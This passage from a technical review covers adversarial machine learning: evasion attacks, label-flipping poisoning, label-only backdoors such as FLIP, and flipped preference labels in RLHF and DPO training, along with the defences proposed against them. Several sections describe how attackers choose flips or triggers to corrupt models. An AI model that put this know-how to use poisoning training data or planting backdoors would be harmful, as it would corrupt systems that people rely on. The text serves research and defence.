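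An attacker can't darken a black pixel or lighten a white one. If this rules out a quarter of the changes, the attacker can still shift the score by 1.176. If it rules out half, the shift is 0.784, which is too small to change the classification of an input with a score of 1.

The kind of limit matters a great deal:

| Limit on the attacker | Largest change in score | Limit needed to change the example's score by 1 |
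|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole change is at most r | r‖w‖ | r = 1.79 |
| Each feature changes by at most ε | ε‖w‖₁ | ε = 0.064 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most s | s × largest \|wⱼ\| | s = 50 |

The PDF attacker faced the third limit, and his best strategy was to put all his changes into the keyword with the largest useful weight. An SVM with equal weights is hard to evade under this limit, because the attacker would have to change 50 pixels completely from black to white or from white to black. The same SVM is the easiest target for an attacker who can change every feature slightly, since for a given ||w|| the sum of the absolute weights, ||w||₁, is largest when the weights are equal.

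The calculation also leads to a defence. Under the second limit, the worst altered version of a training point has the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − yf(x) + ε||w||₁).

Training on this loss is adversarial training for a linear SVM. The problem stays convex, and the defender doesn't have to search for attacks because the loss formula already includes the worst one. In the example, a training point would need a score of 2.568 on the correct side, instead of 1, to avoid any loss. This pushes training toward a smaller ||w||₁.

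### From SVMs to neural networks

Evasion became a large field after Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that image-recognition networks have the same weakness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) credits them with discovering that changes almost imperceptible to people can fool such networks. These networks were becoming the standard tool for recognising images, whereas few people would have used the small linear SVM in the digit test for a serious task.

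A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method, which applies the linear calculation to a network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

For a linear SVM, this is the attack derived above. For a network, it relies on the loss being roughly linear over small changes to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this near-linearity as an explanation for adversarial examples. Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, much as Biggio and colleagues had done.

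Madry and colleagues then built the best-known version of adversarial training on the repeated attack. A linear SVM has an exact formula for the worst change, but a neural network does not, so the defender trains against the strongest changes they can find.

Many other defences failed once attackers adapted to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, published in 2026, lists ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded, seven of the nine defences from a 2018 conference, which Athalye and colleagues circumvented, and thirteen later defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The seven defences from the conference hid or distorted the gradient without making the network robust. The neural networks in the PDF test had looked safe for a similar reason, though this was unintended.

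Classifiers other than neural networks can also be evaded. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) cites successful evasion of SVMs, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly after an attack. The main leaderboard, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. By late 2020, RobustBench's maintainers had counted more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness.

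On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, an ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none after the attack. Madry and colleagues' network kept 44.04%, and the best in late 2020 kept 65.87%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the best scores as of July 2026:

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy (%) | Same model, unaltered images (%) | Best ordinary model, unaltered images (%) |
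|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. The ImageNet attacker can change each pixel by only half the usual amount, so the 62% isn't directly comparable with the other scores.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the listed scores did not improve in 2025 or the first half of 2026. This may be partly because researchers lost interest in the benchmark. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a shift of research towards language models, though they still consider robustness to small changes largely unsolved.

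Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard score 7.6 percentage points lower, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. More than half of those comparisons use a similar architecture because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one.

Even 75.28% is an upper limit because, as Salvatore and colleagues note, an image counts as robust if the attacks tested fail to fool the network, though a stronger attack might succeed. Tests of label flips have the same bias.

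Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in about 10. If the region that a network classifies as "cat" fills nearly the whole space, every image of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This is only a correlation, but a simplified model that replaces the real regions with ellipsoids supports the explanation.

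### What each attacker has to compute

An evasion attacker works with a trained model. For an RBF SVM with 500 support vectors and 784 features, computing each gradient takes roughly 400,000 multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a millisecond. The digit attack took 500 steps and required no training. After each step, the attacker could check progress by evaluating f once.

To make the same check, a label-flipping attacker has to train an SVM. He also needs to know how every dual variable responds to a changed label. In alfa-cr, this means solving a system of equations and updating or retraining the SVM after every gradient step. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a specially designed incremental SVM could make this faster, but leave it to future work.

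The difference is even greater if the attacker or defender wants an exact answer. Comparing |f(x)| with ε||w||₁ is enough to determine whether evasion can change a linear SVM's prediction, but determining whether L label flips can change it requires something like LabelCert's mixed-integer program.

This contrast partly depends on the model. When C is small enough for ScaLabelCert, the score is linear in the labels, just as a linear SVM's score is linear in the features, so the label flipper doesn't have to retrain either. An evader facing an RBF SVM or a neural network has no exact formula for the attack, and gradient descent may stop before it reaches the boundary.

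Evasion also becomes harder when the input can't change gradually. The PDF attacker could handle whole-number keyword counts by choosing the allowed change that best matched the gradient. Rando and colleagues report that gradients are much less useful against language models, whose inputs are discrete text, and that people still find better attacks by hand than automated methods do. Label flips are also discrete, so an attacker who uses them faces this difficulty as well as the retraining problem.

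### Which inputs are exposed

Bal and colleagues claim that false labels, unlike evasion, also threaten inputs far from the boundary. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional drawing rather than a measurement, but for a linear SVM the formulas make the comparison precise.

The inputs that an attacker can move to the boundary by changing each feature by up to ε are those with |f(x)| ≤ ε||w||₁, which form a strip along the boundary. In two dimensions with a small ε, the strip is thin, as in the drawing. In the example with 784 features, it extends to scores of 1.568 on either side, so it covers the whole margin and some reserve vectors beyond it. With enough features, the strip may contain most of the data. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of zero, so an attacker could move every test image it classified correctly across a boundary by changing each pixel by at most 8/255.

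Label flips change the predictions for inputs that lie between the old boundary and the new one. If the flips tilt a linear boundary, these inputs lie in two wedges that widen with distance from where the boundaries cross. Tilting the boundary by 30° about the centre of a round cloud of data changes the predictions for a sixth of the points, including some far from the old boundary. With an RBF kernel, the changes can be more local.

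Which attack exposes more inputs therefore depends on ε, the number of features and the flip budget, and there is no natural way to equate flipping one label in a hundred with changing every pixel by 0.1.

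## Label flips against neural networks and preference data

Evasion attacks on SVMs needed little change to work on neural networks, because the attacker could still follow a gradient. Label-flipping attacks took longer to extend to networks. As late as 2023, researchers working on networks regarded the earlier label-flipping attacks as attacks on simple two-class models. As with SVMs, chosen flips harm networks more than random ones do, and defences that cope with random noise often fail against chosen flips. But nobody has found an efficient way to compute the worst flips for a network.

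### Why networks are harder to attack

Unlike training an SVM, training a neural network is a non-convex problem with many solutions. The solution a network reaches depends on its random starting weights and the order of the training examples, so an attacker who knows the data and the training program still can't predict the exact result of his flips. A network also has no dual variables for him to rank. To choose flips by gradient, he would have to differentiate through the entire training process, which *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes as computationally intractable. Infinitely wide networks are an exception because they train like SVMs, which allows LabelCert to certify them.

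Large networks can also fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained standard networks without changing their settings. A small version of Google's Inception fitted every random label but classified only 9.78% of the test images correctly, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

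A network can therefore fit all of an attacker's false labels, whereas in an SVM the cap C may leave some of them unfitted. But a network can fit a false label without misclassifying similar images. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to the level of guessing. The networks had memorised the noise and still learned from the remaining true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this combination as a puzzle, since classical theory would predict good generalisation only from a simpler class of models. An RBF SVM can also memorise any labels on distinct points if C is large enough.

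The false labels do most of their harm late in training. In one later experiment with 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, an ordinary network's accuracy rose to 79.9% and then fell to 64.8%. Networks usually learn the true labels first, so a label that still has a high loss after a few rounds of training is probably false. Many methods for learning from noisy labels rely on this.

### BadLabel: flipping the obvious examples

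Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, designed flips that defeat such methods. They give every image a score for each class, starting at 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. They then train a network on the clean labels for 120 epochs, or passes through the data. With the usual cross-entropy loss, their update changes the score for class j after each epoch by

α log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability that the network assigns to class j and α is a small constant. Suppose the network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck. With α = 0.1, the scores fall by 0.01, 0.24 and 0.46. The algorithm rescales the scores and repeats this every epoch. At the end, it picks the images with the lowest score for any class and gives each of them that class as its label, so this cat might become a truck.

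BadLabel avoids the bilevel problem because it never trains a network on the flipped labels. In effect it is furthest-first flipping for many classes. It takes the examples that the clean network classifies most easily and gives them the least plausible labels. Furthest-first did little damage to tuned RBF SVMs, but BadLabel flips a much larger share of the labels. Its false labels also form clusters, which leaves fewer correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh them.

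Zhang, Song and colleagues tested 11 methods for learning from noisy labels. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs:

| Accuracy (%) | Random, 20% | BadLabel, 20% | Random, 40% | BadLabel, 40% | Random, 60% | BadLabel, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6 | 75.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 35.7 |
| Co-teaching | 89.0 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 55.5 | 58.0 | 13.0 |
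| RoG | 87.5 | 85.9 | 74.8 | 64.2 | 52.4 | 35.9 |
| DivideMix | 96.0 | 82.1 | 94.7 | 57.7 | 94.6 | 16.2 |
| ProMix | 97.3 | 94.6 | 96.9 | 44.1 | 90.7 | 21.3 |
| SOP | 96.1 | 82.6 | 95.5 | 61.9 | 94.7 | 36.5 |
| Robust DivideMix | 95.3 | 91.8 | 94.7 | 86.0 | 94.1 | 73.3 |

All 11 existing methods kept an accuracy of at least 74.8% with 40% random flips, but none exceeded 64.2% with 40% BadLabel flips, and six did worse than ordinary training. When only 20% of labels were flipped, ProMix and RoG scored less than 3 points lower with BadLabel than with random flips.

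With 20% of labels flipped, BadLabel lowered an undefended network's accuracy by a modest 7 points or so more than random flips did. Flipping the same share of chosen labels had reduced SVMs to little better than guessing, but the comparison is rough because those SVMs were trained on 500 points from two classes. BadLabel may also be far from the worst possible attack, since it doesn't account for how the network will respond to the flips.

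DivideMix shows why the defences failed. It sorts the training examples into two groups by their loss, keeps the labels in the low-loss group and treats the other images as unlabelled. Under BadLabel, the network fits the false labels first, so after about five epochs they have lower losses than the true labels. Soon afterwards, the two sets of losses are almost indistinguishable. DivideMix may therefore keep the false labels and discard the true ones, much as Curie does when most labels in a cluster are false.

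### The defence against BadLabel

Zhang, Song and colleagues propose a defence, Robust DivideMix, that attacks the labels a second time. After a few epochs, it shifts each label in the direction that raises the loss and measures the losses again. The false labels now have higher losses, probably because the shift is largest where the network's confidence is highest, which at this stage is on the false labels. The method uses the new losses to select a first set of trusted labels. Later it returns to the ordinary losses, but updates its selection only when they separate clearly into two groups.

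Under 40% BadLabel flips, Robust DivideMix reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for DivideMix. The researchers claim the highest accuracy at every flip rate, but in their own tables ProMix did better at 20% on CIFAR-10, and RoG did better on CIFAR-100 by 6 points at 20% and 13 points at 40%. With 80% random flips on CIFAR-10, Robust DivideMix was less accurate than DivideMix, at 61.0% compared with 81.6%. On two datasets with real labelling errors, the two methods differed by less than a point.

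Few attackers could falsify 10,000 of 50,000 labels, as the smallest attack in the table does, or flip 40% of the labels in the RoBERTa test on film reviews. An attacker with a narrower aim needs far fewer flips.

### Backdoors from labels alone

A backdoor makes a model give the answer the attacker wants when the input contains a planted pattern, called a trigger. The usual attack adds the trigger to some training images and relabels them, so a company that collects its own images and pays outsiders only to label them might feel safe.

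In 2022, Chen and colleagues demonstrated an attack on models that list all the objects in an image. The trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and the attacker falsifies the labels of training images that already contain it. The trained model may then miss an object or report one that isn't there. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that this method limits the attacker, who can't add the trigger to an image of his choice and has to rely on images that happen to contain it.

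Jha and colleagues removed this limitation with FLIP, which lets the attacker choose the trigger. FLIP first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using altered images, then looks for labels that would make training on the unaltered images follow a similar path. Because it compares the two paths one step at a time, it doesn't have to differentiate through a complete training run.

In the main test, the attacker wanted a network to classify trucks as deer whenever a faint wave pattern covered the image. The network was a ResNet-32 trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10:

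| Labels flipped | 0 | 150 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks with the trigger classified as deer (%) | 0.1 | 12.4 | 54.9 | 87.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 89.9 |

Flipping 1% of the labels made the backdoor work on 87% of the trucks and reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by less than one point. Relabelling random trucks as deer needed about ten times as many flips, as did relabelling the images that most resembled the trigger. The latter result suggests that FLIP relies on something less obvious than an image's resemblance to the trigger.

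The attack doesn't always work this well. With a trigger of only three altered pixels, 1,500 flips gave a success rate of 30%. The same number of flips gave 70% on a VGG network with the wave pattern and 57% on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more classes.

The randomness of training was only a small obstacle. Jha and colleagues did not know the victim's starting weights and averaged their results over ten runs. The flips also worked on other kinds of network. Flips computed for a ResNet-32 had a 98% success rate on a ResNet-18, compared with 82% for flips computed for the ResNet-18 itself. As in Zhao and colleagues' transfer tests on SVMs, the search against the victim's own type of model did not find the most harmful flips.

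### Checking labels with features that never saw them

Defences against backdoors often train a network on the suspect data and look for anomalies in its features, the numbers it uses internally to represent each image. By then the network has adapted those features to the false labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this adaptation matters. They reproduced FLIP's result with the wave pattern, reaching a 99.7% success rate with 1,500 flips. A second trigger reached only 32%, compared with the published 99.9%, but they had placed a patch in one corner of the image instead of all four.

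They then checked each label against those of the image's nearest neighbours, as Paudice and colleagues had done for linear classifiers. In a test where the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the check with the poisoned network's own features ranked a random false label as more suspicious than a random true one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, the figure was 97%. Features from a network trained on the correct labels gave 99.5%, so the poisoned network's features did badly because it had been trained on false labels.

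Dey and Islam's main defence compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for every class, deletes the suspicious images and retrains the network. For trucks and deer, deleting 6% of the data reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's inventors recommend, reduced it to 1% but deleted 20% of the data. For dogs and cats, Dey and Islam's defence reduced the success rate only from 95% to 24%, and the results were about the same for two other pairs of similar classes. A network trained on clean labels mistakes 6% of dogs with the trigger for cats, so most of the 24% is due to the attack.

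Label flips between similar classes are harder to detect with a nearest-neighbour check. For 265 of the dogs, at least half of the neighbours are cats, so the check would accept the label "cat". No truck has neighbours that are mostly deer, so the check would flag every truck labelled "deer".

When an attacker knew about the class-average check and chose flips to evade it, the check found only 1.4% of them, while the simpler nearest-neighbour check found 58.5%. These flips were also less effective, with a success rate below 30% even without a defence. As with LN-SVM on the four points, the defence that worked best against attackers unaware of it was the easiest for an informed attacker to evade.

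### Flipped preferences

Developers of language models use a different kind of label, recording which of two answers to the same prompt a person prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict these choices and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the choices directly. Flipping a preference label swaps the preferred and rejected answers.

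Research on flipping preference labels is recent. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attackers who add new comparisons and leaves label flips to future work. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a simple attack that reverses all or some of the comparisons about one topic, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences on that topic. The attacker does not use optimisation to choose the flips.

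Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, optimise the flips for DPO, but in a much simpler model than a real language model. It scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights θ. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The loss on one comparison is

log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = β(θᵀv − b),

where b comes from the model before preference training and β is a constant. This is logistic regression on the difference v, a close relative of the linear SVM.

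A flip turns z into −z. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is −β(1 − σ(z))v before the flip and βσ(z)v after it. The flip therefore changes the gradient by βv, whatever θ is. With the hinge loss, the change is twice as large for a point inside the margin as for one outside it, so it depends on the current classifier.

This means the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model. If he wants it to end up with the weights θ†, the total gradient there has to be zero. He computes the gradient g† of the clean training objective at θ† and looks for flips whose vectors βv add up to −g†. Finding the smallest such set is still NP-hard in general, but he can calculate the vectors in advance. No vector is longer than 2β, so he needs at least ||g†||/(2β) flips. If g† has length 10 and β is 1, no attack with fewer than five flips can reach the target exactly, though it might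 still do other damage.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested two search methods on comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test, they made the target by choosing 7 flips among 50 comparisons (14%), so they knew that a solution existed. Both methods found those 7 flips, and the retrained model was at a distance of about 0.012 from the target and about 0.224 from the clean model. The larger test, with 10 flips among 401 comparisons, had the same design. The results show that the search can recover a hidden set of flips, but they don't show that an attacker can reach any target.

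The same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, published a defence in October 2026 in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They delete the K comparisons with the longest vectors v, where K is the largest number of flips they expect. A flip reverses v without changing its length, so the attacker can't influence which comparisons they delete. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

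They trained the same simple kind of model on 160,000 comparisons and flipped 30% of them, which they describe as a stress test and not an estimate of what happens in practice. The damage is the distance (KL divergence) between the resulting model's choices and those of a model trained on clean data:

| How the attacker chose the flips | Damage without deletion | Damage with deletion | Damage with lower weights |
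|---|---|---|---|
| Longest vectors | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Optimised for a target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

(In the second row, all three models also have a penalty that keeps them close to their starting point.)

The first row makes the defence look better than it is, because the attacker flipped the 48,000 comparisons with the longest vectors and the defender deleted 48,000 by the same rule. Hardly any false labels can have survived, so the remaining 0.018 is mostly due to losing 30% of the data. Against the optimised flips, deletion reduced the damage by only 9%. When the attacker flipped less than about 20% of the comparisons, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

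## Why label attacks have been studied less than evasion attacks

Researchers seem to have neglected label attacks, but the neglect is hard to measure. Evasion attacks at least have a running count of papers. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019. It had 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by the Waseda University research group that now continues the list. The group had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026, 226 of them from August.

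These counts are rough. Carlini called his list unfiltered, and its continuation includes every paper that scores 40% or more on a text classifier trained on the old entries. But even if half of the 13,697 entries had nothing to do with evasion, more than 6,800 would remain.

Label flipping doesn't seem to have a list like Carlini's, so its papers have to be counted from the histories that researchers give in their own work. In *BadLabel*, Zhang and colleagues name five attacks up to 2018. The first, by Barreno and colleagues in 2010, labeled legitimate emails as spam. The next two, in 2011 and 2012, targeted SVMs, and the last two, by Zhao and colleagues and by Paudice and colleagues, targeted other linear classifiers. This history leaves out the four attacks in the 2015 paper. But even if it missed nine papers out of ten, there would have been only about 50 label-flipping papers by 2018,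 compared with more than 1,000 papers on Carlini's list in late 2019.

Surveys and textbooks also give label flipping little space. Goldblum and colleagues devote one short subsection of their poisoning survey to it. *Deep Learning Model Security* (2024) covers it in part of a chapter and gives adversarial examples their own chapter.

The gap may not go back to the beginning of the field, at least if all kinds of poisoning are counted. In reviewing research that developed independently of work on adversarial examples in deep networks, *Wild Patterns* (2017) cites ten works on training-time attacks and ten on test-time attacks, with one work in both groups. These references were chosen to illustrate a point and are not a complete count, but they give no sign of an early preference for evasion.

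### What counts as a label attack

The subject looks less neglected if it includes random label noise as well as deliberate attacks. In 2015, Xiao and colleagues noted that researchers had studied random label noise widely, but knew of only a few works on adversarial label noise.

By then, the literature on random label noise was large enough to need its own survey. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2015) sorts the methods into three groups: learning algorithms that noise hardly affects, procedures that clean the labels before training, and algorithms that allow for noise while they learn. Wrong labels have not been neglected if all this work is counted, but it mostly deals with random errors rather than labels flipped by an attacker. The BadLabel tests showed that a method that copes with random flips may fail badly against chosen ones.

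Backdoor research also overlaps with research on label attacks. Jha and colleagues present FLIP as the first label-only backdoor attack for arbitrary triggers, so it belongs in both literatures, but someone searching for "label flipping" could easily miss it.

Federated learning, in which many devices improve a shared model without handing over their data, has its own literature on label flipping. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) traces label flipping from ordinary training, where researchers first studied it, to attacks by malicious devices. Counting only papers on SVMs would leave out all of this work.

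Researchers don't always agree on the classification either. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) classifies an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes as label flipping. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on the same filter in which the spammer adds words from legitimate email to his messages. Training the filter on these messages as spam causes it to block legitimate email too. The labels in this version are correct, since the messages really are spam, and all the harm comes from their contents.

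The neglect is therefore clearest for attacks in which the attacker chooses which existing labels to falsify, although nobody has measured it properly even for these.

### Access to the training data

Researchers may find label-flipping attacks less realistic than evasion attacks because a label flipper needs access to the training data, while an evasion attacker only has to submit an input, but this is an inference. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's capabilities may be constrained, but they present the damage as more impressive for that reason.

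Research on backdoor attacks counts against this explanation. A backdoor attacker usually needs more access than a label flipper because he must also alter images. Yet *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo et al., 2022) describes a growing number of works since the first backdoors in deep networks in 2017.

Label flipping also requires less access than some other kinds of poisoning. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) considers an attacker who can change the training data but has no access to the training procedure. This attacker cannot use bilevel methods, which require simulating that procedure, but can still use other strategies, such as flipping labels.

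Doubts that an attacker could reach the labels may have affected which poisoning attacks researchers chose to study. Researchers with those doubts could study clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can put slightly altered pictures on the web and wait for someone to collect them and label them correctly. Goldblum and colleagues describe one version, the feature collision attack. The attacker changes a picture of a dog until a network's internal features for it resemble those of one particular cat, while the picture still looks like the original dog. A network trained on such pictures may then classify that cat as a dog.

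### The cost of retraining

The closest researchers come to an explanation is the computation needed to retrain a model for every trial. Writing about poisoning in general, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) said in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that existing attacks covered only a limited class of two-class learning algorithms because the gradient calculation was complex.

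Muñoz-González and colleagues replace full training with a limited number of gradient steps, then work backwards through those steps to find how changing a training example affects the final loss. According to Goldblum and colleagues, this takes so much memory that the attacker has to prepare poisoned examples one at a time, and Muñoz-González and colleagues tried it only on a single-layer network.

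*MetaPoison* (Huang et al., 2020) reports that the method fails on deep networks, and that Muñoz-González and colleagues had concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms do. A researcher who accepted this conclusion had an extra reason to study evasion instead, because neural networks were failing badly against evasion attacks.

Since around 2020, the computation needed for retraining has not fully explained why label attacks are studied less. MetaPoison ran its optimisation through the training of realistic networks and poisoned Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for customers. A second attack, Witches' Brew, avoided much of the computation by making the training gradient of the poisoned images point in the direction the attacker wanted. It was the first targeted poisoning attack on a network trained from scratch on ImageNet.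 Both attacks altered images, and FLIP, a comparable attack that altered only labels, did not appear until 2023.

With more than two classes, an attacker who flips labels also has to choose which wrong label to give each point. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* notes that for non-convex models the best choice isn't clear. With ten classes, an attacker who has already chosen 20 images can mislabel them in 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, ways.

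Computing time explains much less of the gap in research for SVMs. Training an SVM on a few hundred points is quick, so an attacker or researcher can run thousands of trials on an ordinary computer. Few people worked on these attacks anyway, so there must be another reason.

### Neural networks and public challenges

Timing is a plausible reason label attacks have been studied less than evasion attacks. Only two years after the first label-flipping attack on SVMs, Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in the neural networks that were taking over image recognition, and researchers easily adapted evasion attacks to them. Carlini's reading guide still begins with Biggio and colleagues' paper on evading SVMs and small neural networks, so newcomers to the larger field continued to read it.

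Label flipping took much longer to follow, so anyone who had lost interest in SVMs would have found little to build on.

Adversarial examples are also easy to illustrate. Two photographs look the same to a reader, but the network classifies one as a panda and the other as something absurd. Papers on label-flipping attacks usually present their results as a table of error rates. This difference probably affected how much attention each subject received, but no one appears to have tested it.

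This explains why research on evasion grew, but it explains less well why research on label flipping stayed small. A famous weakness in neural networks could just as easily have led researchers to look for other weaknesses, including those in training. To some extent it probably did, since the first backdoors in deep networks followed within four years.

Shared tests may also have helped research on evasion attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published code and trained networks as public challenges for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Anyone with a new attack could download the same network, attack it and compare its resulting accuracy with its accuracy under other people's attacks. RobustBench later did this on a larger scale.

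A label-flipping contest would be more awkward to run than an evasion contest, because the organisers would have to fix the training set, the learning algorithm, its settings and the flip budget, then train a model for every entry. Without such rules, researchers choose their own. The settings and training sets changed so much between the 2012 and 2015 tests of alfa that it is hard to say how much the attacks improved.

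No researcher quoted here names benchmarks as the cause of the gap. Madry and colleagues' challenges came early enough to have contributed to the growth of evasion research, but evasion was already a large field when RobustBench appeared. A popular field is more likely to get a leaderboard, so evasion's popularity may partly explain its benchmarks.

Schwarzschild and colleagues eventually built a shared benchmark for poisoning also, a 2020 benchmark for targeted attacks that Goldblum and colleagues describe. Witches' Brew did best on CIFAR-10 when the victim model was trained from scratch, while Bullseye Polytope beat it on Tiny-ImageNet. Both attacks alter images, so the benchmark gave researchers a reason to improve that kind of attack but little reason to work on label flips.

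### Competition from random noise and backdoors

Researchers can justify studying wrong labels without assuming an attacker. Algan and Ulusoy (2019), in *Image Classification with Deep Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, call label noise a common problem because labelling is expensive and some examples are difficult even for experts. A hospital that trains a model on doctors' diagnoses will have some false labels even if nobody tampers with them. It is therefore plausible that some researchers who might otherwise have studied attacks studied random noise instead, though this too is an inference.

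The same literature later produced BadLabel, one of the stronger attacks on neural networks. Research on random noise had given Zhang and colleagues tools and competing methods to compare against, but it probably delayed the suspicion that good results on random flips might be weak evidence about flips chosen by an attacker.

Backdoor attacks compete with label flipping for the attention of people interested in attackers, and they are the more appealing subject. An indiscriminate label-flipping attack makes the model worse, which its owner may notice in the first routine test. A backdoored model can pass the same test because it behaves normally until the trigger appears.

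The number of papers doesn't show how much of the interest in label attacks went to backdoors. Attacks such as FLIP are label-flipping attacks with a trigger, so part of the apparent neglect may come from how researchers name their work.

### Would anyone notice the false labels?

An adversarial example usually looks normal to a person, but a truck labelled "deer" is visibly wrong, so a sceptic may think that the defender should simply check the labels. No one cited here gives this as a reason for the lack of research. However, *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* responds to the problem by suggesting that attackers flip labels only where the error isn't obvious.

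How well checking works depends mainly on how many labels the attacker flips. If the attacker flips 20%, the share that brought SVMs close to random guessing in the 2015 tests, a defender who checks 50 labels at random can expect to find about ten false ones. Unless the data normally contain about that many errors, the defender will know that something has happened.

Smaller attacks are much harder to spot. FLIP's 500 flips were 1% of the training labels. Suppose an attack of that size raised the share of wrong labels from 3%, due to ordinary mistakes, to 4%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the defender would need to check about 2,000 labels and know the usual error rate in advance. The defender would then still have to find the false labels.

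Checking every label is sometimes feasible. At five seconds per picture, one person could check all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in about 69 hours, and a company with something to lose could pay for that. It couldn't do the same for 50,000 suspicious PDF files if each one required an analyst. Algan and Ulusoy's point about experts also applies here, since a second opinion may not reveal the attack if the correct label is uncertain.

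An attacker can exploit this uncertainty but may have to accept a weaker attack, as in Dey and Islam's tests. The ease of checking labels is therefore a fair objection to the large indiscriminate attacks on SVMs, but a poor reason to ignore small targeted ones, especially where correct labels are expensive.

### Who can reach the labels?

One reason to study label flips more is that some systems, such as spam filters that learn from users' reports, take their labels from strangers. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that flipping a small fraction of spam labels can significantly reduce detection.

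An account is easy to open but supplies few of the training labels. If 1,000 users each report the same number of messages, one account supplies 0.1% of the labels, so an attacker would need 200 accounts that always lie to falsify 20% of them. He could mislabel only the messages those accounts receive, whereas alfa and its successors can flip any label in the training set. Someone who can register accounts automatically might still succeed, though the operator could make this harder by giving new accounts less influence.

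A malware author could attack the labels more directly in PDFRate, the malware detector that prompted users to validate its decisions, by submitting his own file and falsely confirming that it was harmless. This would add a new example with a false label instead of changing an old one, so it counts as label flipping only under NIST's broader definition. The attacker chooses the file, which partly makes up for his small share of the data.

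Workers hired to label training data also have the access that a label-flipping attack requires. Goldblum and colleagues warn that organisations increasingly automate and outsource the preparation of training data, often without trustworthy supervision. However, a dishonest worker sees only the examples his employer gives him, and if several workers label each example, he also has to outvote the others.

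Federated learning gives attackers the most control over labels. Each user controls all the data and labels on his own device, as well as the updates he sends to the central server. Some systems encrypt or mask individual updates to protect privacy, which also prevents the server from screening them. But the attacker is limited because he sees only a small part of the training data.

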